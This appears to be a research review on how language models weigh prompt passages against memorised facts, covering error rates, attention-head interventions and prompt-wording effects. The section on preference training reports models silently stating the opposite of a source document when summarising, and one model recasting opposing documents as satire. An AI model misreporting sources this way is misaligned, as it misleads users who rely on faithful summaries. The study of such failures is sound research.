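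Their experiments give some indication. In 2,925 questions, a description fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and the model had to choose between them. In one version the prompt gave only the scientists' names, and in the other it also included their profiles. The error rates were:

| Model and setting | Names only | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% |
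| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% |

Without the profiles, 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model, were not due to ignorance, because the model had correctly answered separate questions about the decisive fact for both scientists. With the profiles, the errors almost disappeared. Text in the prompt can therefore outweigh whatever preferences the models had, which is evidence against the assumption that the prompt doesn't change the odds.

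But information in the prompt didn't always prevent errors. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday problems in which a familiar association suggests the wrong action. In one, payroll scans receipts, a toll agency requires the original for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The correct answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These problems are harder than naming a relation that a passage states, because the model must work out what a stated fact implies.

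The experiments don't show that frequency caused any of these errors. The models' training text is secret, and Hu and colleagues didn't count the associations in a substitute collection of text. They did test whether models favor famous scientists, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views, article length and external links, and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 on high thinking erred on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% otherwise. A likely reason is that models have more information about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts come from associations with particular facts, such as an award or a university, and not from fame itself.

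### Three kinds of frequency

"Frequency" can refer to how often an entity appears in the training text, how often two entities appear together, or how often the text states a particular relation between them. In an invented example, a collection has 500,000 documents that mention Brad Pitt. Of these, 10,000 also mention *Moneyball*, 6,000 say he starred in it and 300 say he produced it. The ratio of starring to producing is 20 to 1 and depends only on the last two figures, so it wouldn't change if the number of documents about the pair doubled and the mix of relations stayed the same.

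The number of documents behind a ratio can still affect how strong a model's preference is. A ratio of 20 to 1 based on thousands of documents probably produces a stronger preference than the same ratio based on 21. This would fit the weak link Du and colleagues found between frequency and susceptibility to context. Context easily changed the model's answer for some rare entity-answer pairs but not others, and seldom did so for very frequent pairs. The researchers measured frequency by counting how often an entity and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other, whatever the text said about them.

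McKenna and colleagues found that entity frequency had an effect of its own when they replaced the original names with random real ones. GPT-3.5 identified 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% with names that were rare in news text, and 55.3% with common ones. Familiar names seem to have interfered with the task, even though the new sentences were unlikely to match anything the model had memorised.

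*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) explains that relying on pair counts is a problem because a model that predicts an answer because it often occurs with the subject ignores the words that convey the relation. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts that connect them. For example, such a model might learn to associate Hanks with Playtone without learning how the two are related.

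The main studies measured different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted or controlled | Was the answer in text supplied at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | an entity and its answer close together | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained models | statements with one answer or another after similar prompts | mostly no |
| Zhang and colleagues, OLMo | mentions of a group, such as male nurses | no |
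| Huang and colleagues | statements with one answer or another after similar prompts | no |
| McKenna and colleagues | a relation's wording across all entities, and single entities | yes |
| Hu and colleagues | the fame of single entities | in some tests |

None of these studies counted how often real training text states each relation between a particular pair of entities and then gave the model a passage stating the rarer one. The count is also hard to infer from the model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* could estimate from a model's internal activity how often an entity had appeared in training, but its estimates for pairs were barely better than a simple baseline.

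OLMo makes the missing experiment possible. A tester could estimate the counts for a few hundred pairs, give the model equally clear passages that state the rarer relation, and fit

log(odds of the frequent relation) = a + b × log(count of frequent relation / count of rarer relation).

If b is 1, the counts act as prior odds at full strength, and if it is 0, they have no effect. The Llama 2 figures for where an event happened imply a b of about 0.44, but those prompts contained no passage. The constant a would measure how strongly the passages weigh against the frequent relation. Adding the pair's total count to the formula would separate the effect of a familiar pair from that of a frequent relation.

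## How memory and context compete inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to this state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for each possible next token.

Two kinds of component add to a token's state. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's state. A feed-forward layer works on one token's state at a time. It compares the state with patterns learned in training and adds a set of numbers for each pattern that matches. Many researchers therefore think feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

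Because the components add their outputs together, a researcher can estimate how far each one pushes the model towards either of two answers:

score of answer A − score of answer B ≈ sum of every component's contribution to that difference.

The difference between the scores for A and B is the logarithm of the odds of A against B, the same odds that Bayes' rule describes. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that models recall even a single fact by adding the contributions of four mechanisms, and one alone may not be enough to produce the answer.

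### One question, step by step

Suppose a prompt contains the false sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. The usual account of what happens has four steps:

1. When the model reads "Poland", its layers add stored associations to that token's state, including Warsaw.
2. Some attention heads carry Warsaw from there to the final token.
3. Other heads attend to "London" in the passage and copy it to the final token.
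4. The two candidates compete in the later layers, and the one with the higher score becomes the answer. In the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the two separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

The first step is the least certain. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can recall Apple or copy Google, and located the memorised answer at the product's name. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work and found that many of the product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contain the answer. In the larger of the two original models, Pythia 6.9B, the memorised answer was strongest at the end of the relation phrase ("was developed by") rather than at the name.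 One likely reason is that the model is already predicting the next word at that point, so the association may still have started at the name.

Researchers can test an account like this by recording the components' activity and seeing which activity goes with which answer, or by changing a component and seeing whether the answer changes. Only the second method shows that a component affects the answer, and its result still depends on how large the change was and how closely it resembled the network's normal activity.

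### Heads that favour memory or the passage

The Poland prompt comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They combined 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 such prompts, and worked mainly with Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 attention heads. On a sample of 200 prompts, they calculated how much each head contributed to the difference in score between the two cities. Some heads consistently shifted the difference towards the memorised capital, and others towards the city in the passage.

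Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 26% to 86.2% across all the prompts, and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

A negative multiplier does more than switch a head off, because it makes the head push in the opposite direction. Invented contributions to the score of Warsaw minus the score of London show the difference:

| Memory head | Its contribution | Copying heads | Everything else | Total | Odds of Warsaw to London |
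|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4 to 1 |
| Switched off | 0 | −2.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 1 to 5 |
| Multiplied by −0.7 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.9 | −3.7 | 1 to 40 |

The experiment therefore proves that a single head can control the answer, but it probably overstates how much that head normally decides.

Pythia gave the memorised capital more often for countries that were common in its training text, but this pattern disappeared once Yu and colleagues reversed the memory head. That suggests frequency has its effect through this head, although only 4% of answers still came from memory, so any remaining pattern could only have been small. Strengthening a head that favoured the passage worked less well, raising the share of answers taken from the passage by 12 percentage points and leaving the effect of frequency in place.

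The memory head's weights mostly favoured geographical words, and it did not control memory in general. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, the same intervention reduced both memorised answers and answers from the passage, and the model produced more invalid answers.

Jin, Cao and colleagues used the same division into memory heads and context heads in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). They concluded that the conflict arises where the network combines the two groups' outputs. A head can also favour memory without recalling anything. Ortu and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that attended to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its score. Multiplying the attention of two of these heads by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

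Dotsinski and colleagues got a similar result, an increase from 5% to 46%, with a cleaner set of prompts. They then replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small gave the factual answer to these prompts 49.8% of the time without any intervention. Much of the copying in the original experiment was therefore the model finishing a sentence it had just read rather than relying on the passage for facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, interventions on the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

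### Heads that change roles

If memory heads and context heads were fixed types, a developer could find them once and adjust them. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with a dataset that Fouilhé and colleagues call ParaConflict. It covers six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, company founders, company headquarters, athletes' sports and books' authors. There are about 200 facts of each of the first three kinds and 500 of each of the others. Every fact comes in three versions:

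- a plain prompt, such as "Lebron James plays the sport of"
- the same prompt after one false sentence, which gives the sport as tennis
- a question after a whole paragraph about James's career in tennis.

The researchers switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B on the questions about capitals. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after one sentence, and then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a paragraph. The table gives the changes in probability:

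| Head (layer, number) | Passage's answer, after one sentence | Passage's answer, after a paragraph | Memorised answer, after one sentence | Memorised answer, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

All four heads supported memory after one sentence, but two of them supported the passage after a paragraph. The researchers tested this by removing the heads, so the result is causal. It doesn't show why those two heads changed roles, because the paragraph is longer than the sentence, repeats the false answer several times and ends in a question.

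Interventions also interfered with one another. In the paragraph version, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the single most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. This is probably because each change alters what later heads receive, so they no longer do what they did when the researchers tested them alone.

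Li and colleagues explain the change of roles with a small mathematical model in which one head does both jobs. It attends to the passage's answer with strength C₁ and to the entity's name with strength C₂. It turns what it finds into a score for the passage's answer with strength C₃ and for the memorised answer with strength C₄. The passage wins if

e^C₁ × C₃ > e^C₂ × C₄.

If C₃ and C₄ are equal, C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 3, the memorised answer outweighs the one from the context. Raising C₁ to 4 reverses the result without changing what the head has stored. In a simplified setting, the researchers proved that ordinary training produces such a head when a model must learn both facts and copying. The strengths depend partly on how many examples of each task the model is trained on, which would fit the link between frequency and memorised answers.

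Their remedy, JuICE (Just Run Twice), uses only the attention heads that help in every version of the prompt, and needs just four examples to find them. The model first runs normally while the program saves those heads' outputs. During a second run, the program adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, which reflect what the heads did before any intervention disturbed them.

JuICE can push a model toward either its memory or the passage. The table shows accuracy when the passage's answer was correct, averaged over five datasets. PH3, an earlier method by Jin and colleagues, removes attention heads.

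| Model | Unchanged | PH3 | JuICE with one run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 45.0% | 60.0% | 52.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 51.9% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4% | 55.6% | 53.4% | 66.8% |

The averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because they include the task that supplied the examples for choosing heads. That task, completing proverbs with an unexpected word, showed the largest gains, about 50 points. NQ-Swap, which consists of questions about passages with substituted entities, is closer to the problem of override. Accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 38.7% to 58.4% for Gemma, from 24.5% to 49.5% for Llama 2 and from 18.5% to 35.3% for Llama 3.

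Pushing the model toward its memorised answer doesn't help against overrides, but it showed that the memorised fact was still available in Gemma's network even when it almost never reached the output. After a false paragraph, Gemma gave the memorised answer 0.2% of the time, and JuICE raised this to 73.4%.

### Attending to the passage and then losing it

A model might attend to the right words and still answer from memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ReDeEP* that this is common. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents and that people marked for unsupported statements. In their account, copying heads find the relevant text, later parts of the network fail to retain it, and feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge.

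Each part of this account has its own score. The context score compares the final states of the passage tokens a head attends to most with the state of the token the model is writing. The more similar they are, the higher the score. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's predictions for the next token. In responses with unsupported statements, context scores were lower for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, and knowledge scores were higher in the late feed-forward layers. The heads with the largest differences in context score tended to be copying heads (correlation 0.41).

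These are correlations, and the scores are close to measuring the error itself. If a model writes something that isn't in the passage, its words will resemble the passage less, whichever head is examined. Almost every head showed the difference, which fits this explanation. The knowledge score has a similar weakness, because a feed-forward layer can change a prediction for reasons other than recalling a fact.

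To test whether the model had failed to attend to the relevant text, Sun and colleagues identified the part of the document that received the most attention while the model generated each unsupported statement. GPT-4o classified this part as relevant to the error in 77.5% of cases. So the model usually attended to the right place, but attention doesn't show what information a head took from there.

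Two interventions support the account in part. The researchers replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random values and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Each change reduced the probability of correct responses more than the same change to neighbouring components did. The first result shows that the copying heads matter for correct responses, but not that they had failed in the incorrect ones. The second comes from an increase far outside normal operation. A milder intervention, which strengthened copying heads and weakened feed-forward layers whenever the scores indicated a problem, made responses somewhat more truthful, as judged by GPT-4o. None of the tests established that the unsupported statements were memorised, so the results aren't specific to cases where memory overrode the context.

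In the experiments with GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, however, attention heads contributed more than feed-forward layers to the competition between "Apple" and "Google". Both findings could be right if feed-forward layers supply a fact early on and attention heads carry it to the final token.

### Losing the word that matters

A passage may express a relation in a single word, such as "produced", and the network may lose that information. Knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent statement suppresses a rare one, is a similar problem. Huang and colleagues examined the internals of their small Pythia models to see how it appears and disappears during training. The prompts consisted of random tokens. The frequent and rare statements shared four tokens and differed in a fifth.

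The researchers extracted a circuit, the small part of the network that matters most for a task. They ran the model on the rare prompt and the frequent one, and recorded how each component's activity differed. From these differences they estimated how much each connection between components helped the model prefer the rare answer, and discarded the weak connections.

When overshadowing was severe, the heads in the circuit paid little attention to the distinguishing token. As the model recovered, heads appeared that gave this token more than a fifth of their attention, more than an even spread would give it. In one example, a head in layer 5 and the feed-forward layer after it moved the rare answer ahead of the frequent one.

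Attention and accuracy improved together, but further training could have caused both, so this doesn't prove that attention caused the recovery. Huang and colleagues also removed weak connections from a model with 410 million weights until it gave the rare answer to prompts it had got wrong. However, they chose how much to remove based on what most favoured the rare answer, and they report no success rate over a larger set of prompts. Their prompts also contained no passage. The finding still suggests checking whether heads attend less to "produced" when the model overrides the passage and answers "starring".

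### Asking the model which source it used

Asking the model whether its answer came from the passage would be simpler. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, October 2026) studied how models answer that question. It used 155 facts covering eight relations, such as capital, author and inventor, and tested two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 (7 to 32 billion weights). A model read a one-sentence document, answered a question about the fact, and then had to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". For example, the expected replies were "Tokyo" and "context" after "The capital of France is Tokyo", but "Paris" and "knowledge" after a sentence about snow.

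While reading, a model saves information about each token for later tokens to use. The researchers edited this saved information after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. The results were:

| Edit | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the document or replace it with another | 0% |
| Replace the saved state of the question and answer with that from a run with the other source | 100% |
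| Push that saved state in a direction that separates the two sources (two smaller models) | 98.9–100% |
| Push it equally far in random directions (two smaller models) | at most 1.1% |

The models could quote the new document but didn't use it to decide what to report. The second edit didn't change the words of the question or answer. The report therefore depends on a trace that the model leaves while answering, and the evidence for this is causal.

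The trace is also connected to the choice of answer. When the researchers applied the same push while the models were still answering, 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's switched from the document to memory, even though the models had been instructed to use the document. A push in the opposite direction switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document, even though the prompt warned that the document might contain errors. Random pushes switched few answers, except in the second test, where they switched 24% of OLMo's.

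None of this shows that the reports are reliable. Afendulev and colleagues analysed only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. When a document contained a false fact, the expected answer was the false one, so they excluded every override, meaning every run in which the model ignored the document and answered from memory. The trace could also record only that a relevant document was present, not that the model used it. In that case, a model that overrides a passage might still report "context".

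### Repeating the experiments for relations

The interventions on heads and the study of source reports mostly change the second entity of a triple. Even in ParaConflict's questions about company founders, the answer is a person's name, not a relation. The results may not carry over to relations, because choosing a relation is a different task from choosing an entity.

An attention head can copy "London" from the passage about Poland because the word appears there. A passage saying that Tom Hanks founded Playtone doesn't contain the word "founder", so the model has to turn "founded" into that label. If the prompt lists the possible answers, it contains both "founder" and "owner", and a copying head could copy either. The memorised relation also links a pair of names, so it may not enter the model's internal state until the model has read the second name.

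The main steps to repeat, ideally with pairs for which the model is known to make overrides, are:

1. **Find where the frequent relation appears.** Convert the internal state after each name, and at the final token, into scores for "owner" and "founder", layer by layer.
2. **Test whether the stated relation gets through.** Write two passages that differ only in "founded" and "owns", and move the internal state of one word into the other passage. If the answer changes, the model uses that word. Repeating the move at the final token, layer by layer, would show where the information takes effect or disappears. Qin and colleagues made a similar exchange, but of a person's name.
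3. **Identify the heads again.** Calculate each head's contribution to the score of "owner" minus the score of "founder", then switch the heads off one at a time. The passages should vary in length and wording, because a head's role may depend on both.
4. **Check for a simple bias.** An intervention could make the model answer "founder" more often whatever the passage states. It should also leave "owner" in place when the passage states ownership, and it should have less to correct when the names are invented.
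5. **Ask for the source after an override.** The test needs passages that the model has ignored, alongside passages it has followed, to show whether its reports distinguish them.

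## What makes a model follow the passage or its memory

The same attention head can promote the remembered answer in one prompt and the passage's answer in another, so a model's answers may also depend on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, on 31 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 120 million to 32 billion weights. For Qwen3 and Ministral-3, they compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that were then post-trained to act as assistants.

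The prompts followed the pattern of the Poland example: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The facts came from ParaConflict's six categories. In some experiments the researchers checked up to ten tokens of generated text for the two answers, and in others they compared the answers' probabilities. All the questions ask for the second entity of a triple, not for a relation, and none specifies whether to answer from the passage or from memory.

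### Model size

Larger models tended to give more memorised answers. Across all six categories, the rank correlation between model size and the share of memorised answers was +0.53, where +1 would mean the share rose with every step up in size.

| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memorised answers (average) | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
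| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |

Part of the reason is that larger models know more. Without a false sentence in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model answered 13% of the questions correctly and the largest 53%. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name any of the books' authors, so they had no memorised answer to give. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion weights knew most of them. These two categories have the weakest correlations, which suggests that size matters less once a model knows the fact.

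The pattern also differs between model families. Larger Pythia models gave fewer memorised answers about company headquarters (−0.56), but size made little difference to post-trained Qwen3 models' answers about capitals (+0.14).

### Familiar entities

To test the effect of familiarity, Fouilhé and colleagues sorted countries into ten groups by how common their names are in a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and news. They looked for a correlation of at least 0.3 between a country's frequency and its share of memorised answers, and a difference of at least five percentage points between the most common and rarest groups. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. In Pythia 12B, the share of memorised answers rose from 10.9% for the rarest countries to 74.5% for the most common. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the share fell from 11.4% to 9.3%.

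The researchers offer two explanations for the missing effect. Qwen3 reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries too well for frequency to matter. Alternatively, word frequencies in general text may poorly reflect those in Qwen3's training data, which is secret.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. Qwen3 base models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights were reportedly trained on the same amount of text, yet they show a clear frequency effect (correlations of 0.58 to 0.72). If the frequency measure were the problem, it should have hidden the effect in these models too. The effect may disappear only when a model has both a lot of training text and enough weights to store what it learns.

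The post-trained Qwen3-14B gave memorised answers at most 2.4% of the time in any group, so a difference between groups would be hard to detect, and its result is little evidence for or against an effect. Its base version gave them 21% to 32% of the time and still showed no effect.

### Post-training

Post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. In Ministral-3 Reasoning, a version trained to reason before answering, the share fell by 5.0 points. Individual results varied more. For books' authors, the share fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 points in Ministral-3 8B Instruct.

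These figures may not describe how the models behave in normal use. To treat all the models alike, the researchers gave the assistants plain text without the usual chat format. The ten-token limit also left the reasoning models no room to reason.

### The passage and the text around it

The share of answers from the prompt rose in every model when a fluent paragraph of about 120 tokens elaborating the false claim replaced the single false sentence. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. The share reached at least 90% in 27 of the 31 models. The exceptions were the smallest Pythia model (82%) and the three Ministral-3 Instruct models (71% to 76%). Repetition may explain some of the increase, since just writing the false sentence twice raised the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

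But a model can give the passage's answer without understanding the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to the form "The capital of Poland is not London" and compared the probabilities of the city in the prompt and the real capital. The smallest Pythia model preferred the city in the prompt 96% of the time before the change and 97% after it. In Pythia 12B, the share fell from 51% to 9%. A similar control would help in a test of relations, because a model that answers "founder" after reading that Hanks did *not* found Playtone is probably copying.

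Unrelated text also changed the answers. When the researchers put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the share of answers from the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B. When the paragraph came before the false sentence, the share was only 41%. The effect was inconsistent in other model families, where the share rose by 22.8 points in one Ministral-3 model and fell by 38.8 points in another. A tester comparing two passages should therefore use the same surrounding text in the same order for both.

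### The wording of the question

Wording had the largest effect in the study. The researchers kept the false sentence and asked for the capital in five ways. One was the question above, and the others were unfinished sentences:

- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital 0.0% of the time with the question and 95.0% of the time with "Of course". This 95-point difference is the largest in the paper's test of all 31 models. The abstract gives 80 points, which seems to come from a smaller test of the Pythia models alone. The GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points.

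"Of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, while "I learned that" suggests something the speaker has recently read. Models may use these cues to decide whether the question is about the world or the text. If so, much of the difference comes from an ambiguous request, and a test with only one wording could make a model look almost unaffected by memory or almost unable to follow a passage.

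### Naming the source

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata proposed that studies of knowledge conflict disagree because they mix three situations, or "regimes", in which different things matter most:

1. **The model sees only a document and a question.** The quality of the document matters most.
2. **The model has already given its own answer when it sees the document.** What matters most is how well it knows the fact.
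3. **The instructions name the source to use.** These instructions matter most.

The table shows how often five models followed a false sentence. The second and third columns of figures cover questions for which the model had already given its own answer.

| Model | Sentence and question only | Own answer first, obscure subjects | Own answer first, popular subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
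|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially 100% of the time. Under the other instruction, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time. Both instructions were tested on the same 100 questions with the same false sentences, so the instruction alone caused this drop.

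The boundary between the first two regimes is less clear. Under the framework, familiarity should hardly matter when the model sees only a document and a question, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects and 72.0% for popular ones. Fouilhé and colleagues used the same kind of prompt and found a familiarity effect in 17 models. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the quality of the document, but the effect of fluent paragraphs in the 31-model study supports the part of the framework about document quality.

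### Tasks that need knowledge

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They found claims that a model consistently endorsed, then gave it a passage that agreed with the claim, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For the claim that debris from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute the grooves to the gravity of Mars and an absurd one to a dance party.

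Contradictions between the passage and the model's beliefs barely affected a task that only required copying a sentence from the passage. They lowered scores more when the model had to interpret the passage and choose among four answers, even though it was instructed to ignore its beliefs. On this task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its beliefs, the largest drop among the six models tested.

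That seems to conflict with the near-perfect results of Jeripity Venkata, but there the model could copy a name from a document of one plain sentence. The 31 points are also a drop in accuracy, which may include errors other than memorised answers. Naming a relation probably falls between the two tasks, since it takes more than copying but little inference.

### When the passage should not win

Sun and colleagues tested questions that call for memory by asking for the model's own knowledge and including a passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when it contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Repeating or explaining the passage's claim made models rely on the passage more, which helped on tasks about the passage but could hurt on tasks that called for memory.

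Memory is also useful when the user wants the truth and the passage may be wrong. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false news passages about events before their training cutoff. When GPT-5.1 could use both the passage and its memory and had to give the answer it believed, it adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time. The rate rose to 74.8% when it was instructed to check the passage's reliability and then answer from the passage or abstain. The second prompt included a check but also made the passage the main source, and a model can't always detect a plausible false name from the text alone.

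The same prompt lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained more. For events after its training, it adopted 92.0% of false answers even when it was free to use its own knowledge, because it seldom had a correct answer of its own.

A passage should therefore not decide the answer when the user asks what the model knows, or when the user wants the truth and the passage is unreliable. If the user wants to compare the passage with the model's memory, the model should report both answers. But in relation extraction, the question is what the text states, so the model should not replace the stated relation with one from memory. If the text is wrong, a separate fact-check can mark the relation as false without replacing it.

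### Preference training

Assistants sometimes alter a passage's claim when asked only to report it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) by having models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair had the same text, except that one made a claim the model would agree with and the other made an opposing claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99.0% of the documents whose claims it would agree with, but only 66.7% of those with opposing claims.

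In models whose intermediate versions are public, the gap grew most during preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. For Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, the gap rose from 4.2 points before this stage to 31.2 after. On documents about health, science and social bias, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

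To see whether safety training was responsible, Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety examples. Without them, the model reported sensitive documents more faithfully (by 7.5 points after preference training), but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The model reported factual and mathematical documents slightly less faithfully. They conclude that departures from the source on such topics come mainly from stored knowledge.

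Safety training is unlikely to explain why a model answers "founder" instead of "visitor", since neither relation is sensitive. The most relevant figures come from a version of the experiment in which 19 open-weight models answered a question about each document instead of summarising it. The average gap was 30.6 points for sensitive topics, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for subjective topics, on which the models had no firm belief.

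### The model's confidence

In *When Do LLMs Listen?*, Ghanbari and Dividino (2026) added statements from knowledge graphs to multiple-choice questions and measured how the probabilities of the answers changed. Consistent with Bayes' rule, statements against an answer had little effect when the model had given it a much higher probability than the others, and models switched answers more easily when several were about equally likely.

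Models with no clear preference, however, rarely changed their first choice, even when a statement made another answer more probable. This is surprising, since a weak preference should be easy to overturn. The statements were background for questions about the world, so ignoring them is a different error from misreporting a passage.

A model's stated confidence is a weaker signal of whether it will follow the passage. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had eight model variants answer 200 factual questions and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Six variants followed a false document more often when they were less confident, but the correlations were only −0.16 to −0.23. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with or without extended reasoning, the correlation was close to zero.

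### Reasoning before answering

Extended reasoning lets a model reason at length before it answers. Jeripity Venkata tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with this feature on and off. When the instructions said to use only the document, all eight variants followed the document 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the memorised answer, so the test could not show whether extended reasoning reduces memorised answers. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning even when the feature was off, so the test did not compare reasoning with no reasoning.

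Overrides could still happen even though none appeared in about 200 questions. Half of the questions were about obscure subjects, where a model may have had nothing to recall. For any one model, zero errors on the roughly 100 questions about popular subjects is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

In other tasks, reasoning improves accuracy without making a model less dependent on familiar names. In *MemoReason*, the reasoning version of OLMo-3 7B beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on documents with real names and by 12.6 points on those with invented names, so the advantage of real names grew slightly.

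Reasoning can also lead a model to argue against its source. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to reason before summarising, the gap for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised only 10.3% of the opposing documents faithfully, often because it treated them as fiction or satire. It also treated some accurate documents this way, so its rate of faithful summaries for documents it should agree with fell to 42.4%.

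### How common the error is now

The results for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that models rarely override a short document that states the answer when they are told to use only that document. The nearest figures for relations come from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open models on turning triples into sentences. The two largest, Qwen3.5 122B and GPT-OSS 120B, put a wrong relation between the correct entities in 0.7% to 1.3% of their outputs. The three smallest did so in 4.1% to 6.1%.

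These rates cover all wrong relations, and the study doesn't show how many were the frequent relation for the pair. In the two largest models, the rate was 0.7% both for triples they considered true and for those they considered false, so disbelief didn't seem to cause the errors. In the false triples, the entities had been changed but the relations hadn't. Reading a relation from a triple is also easier than finding it in a passage, because the triple names it.

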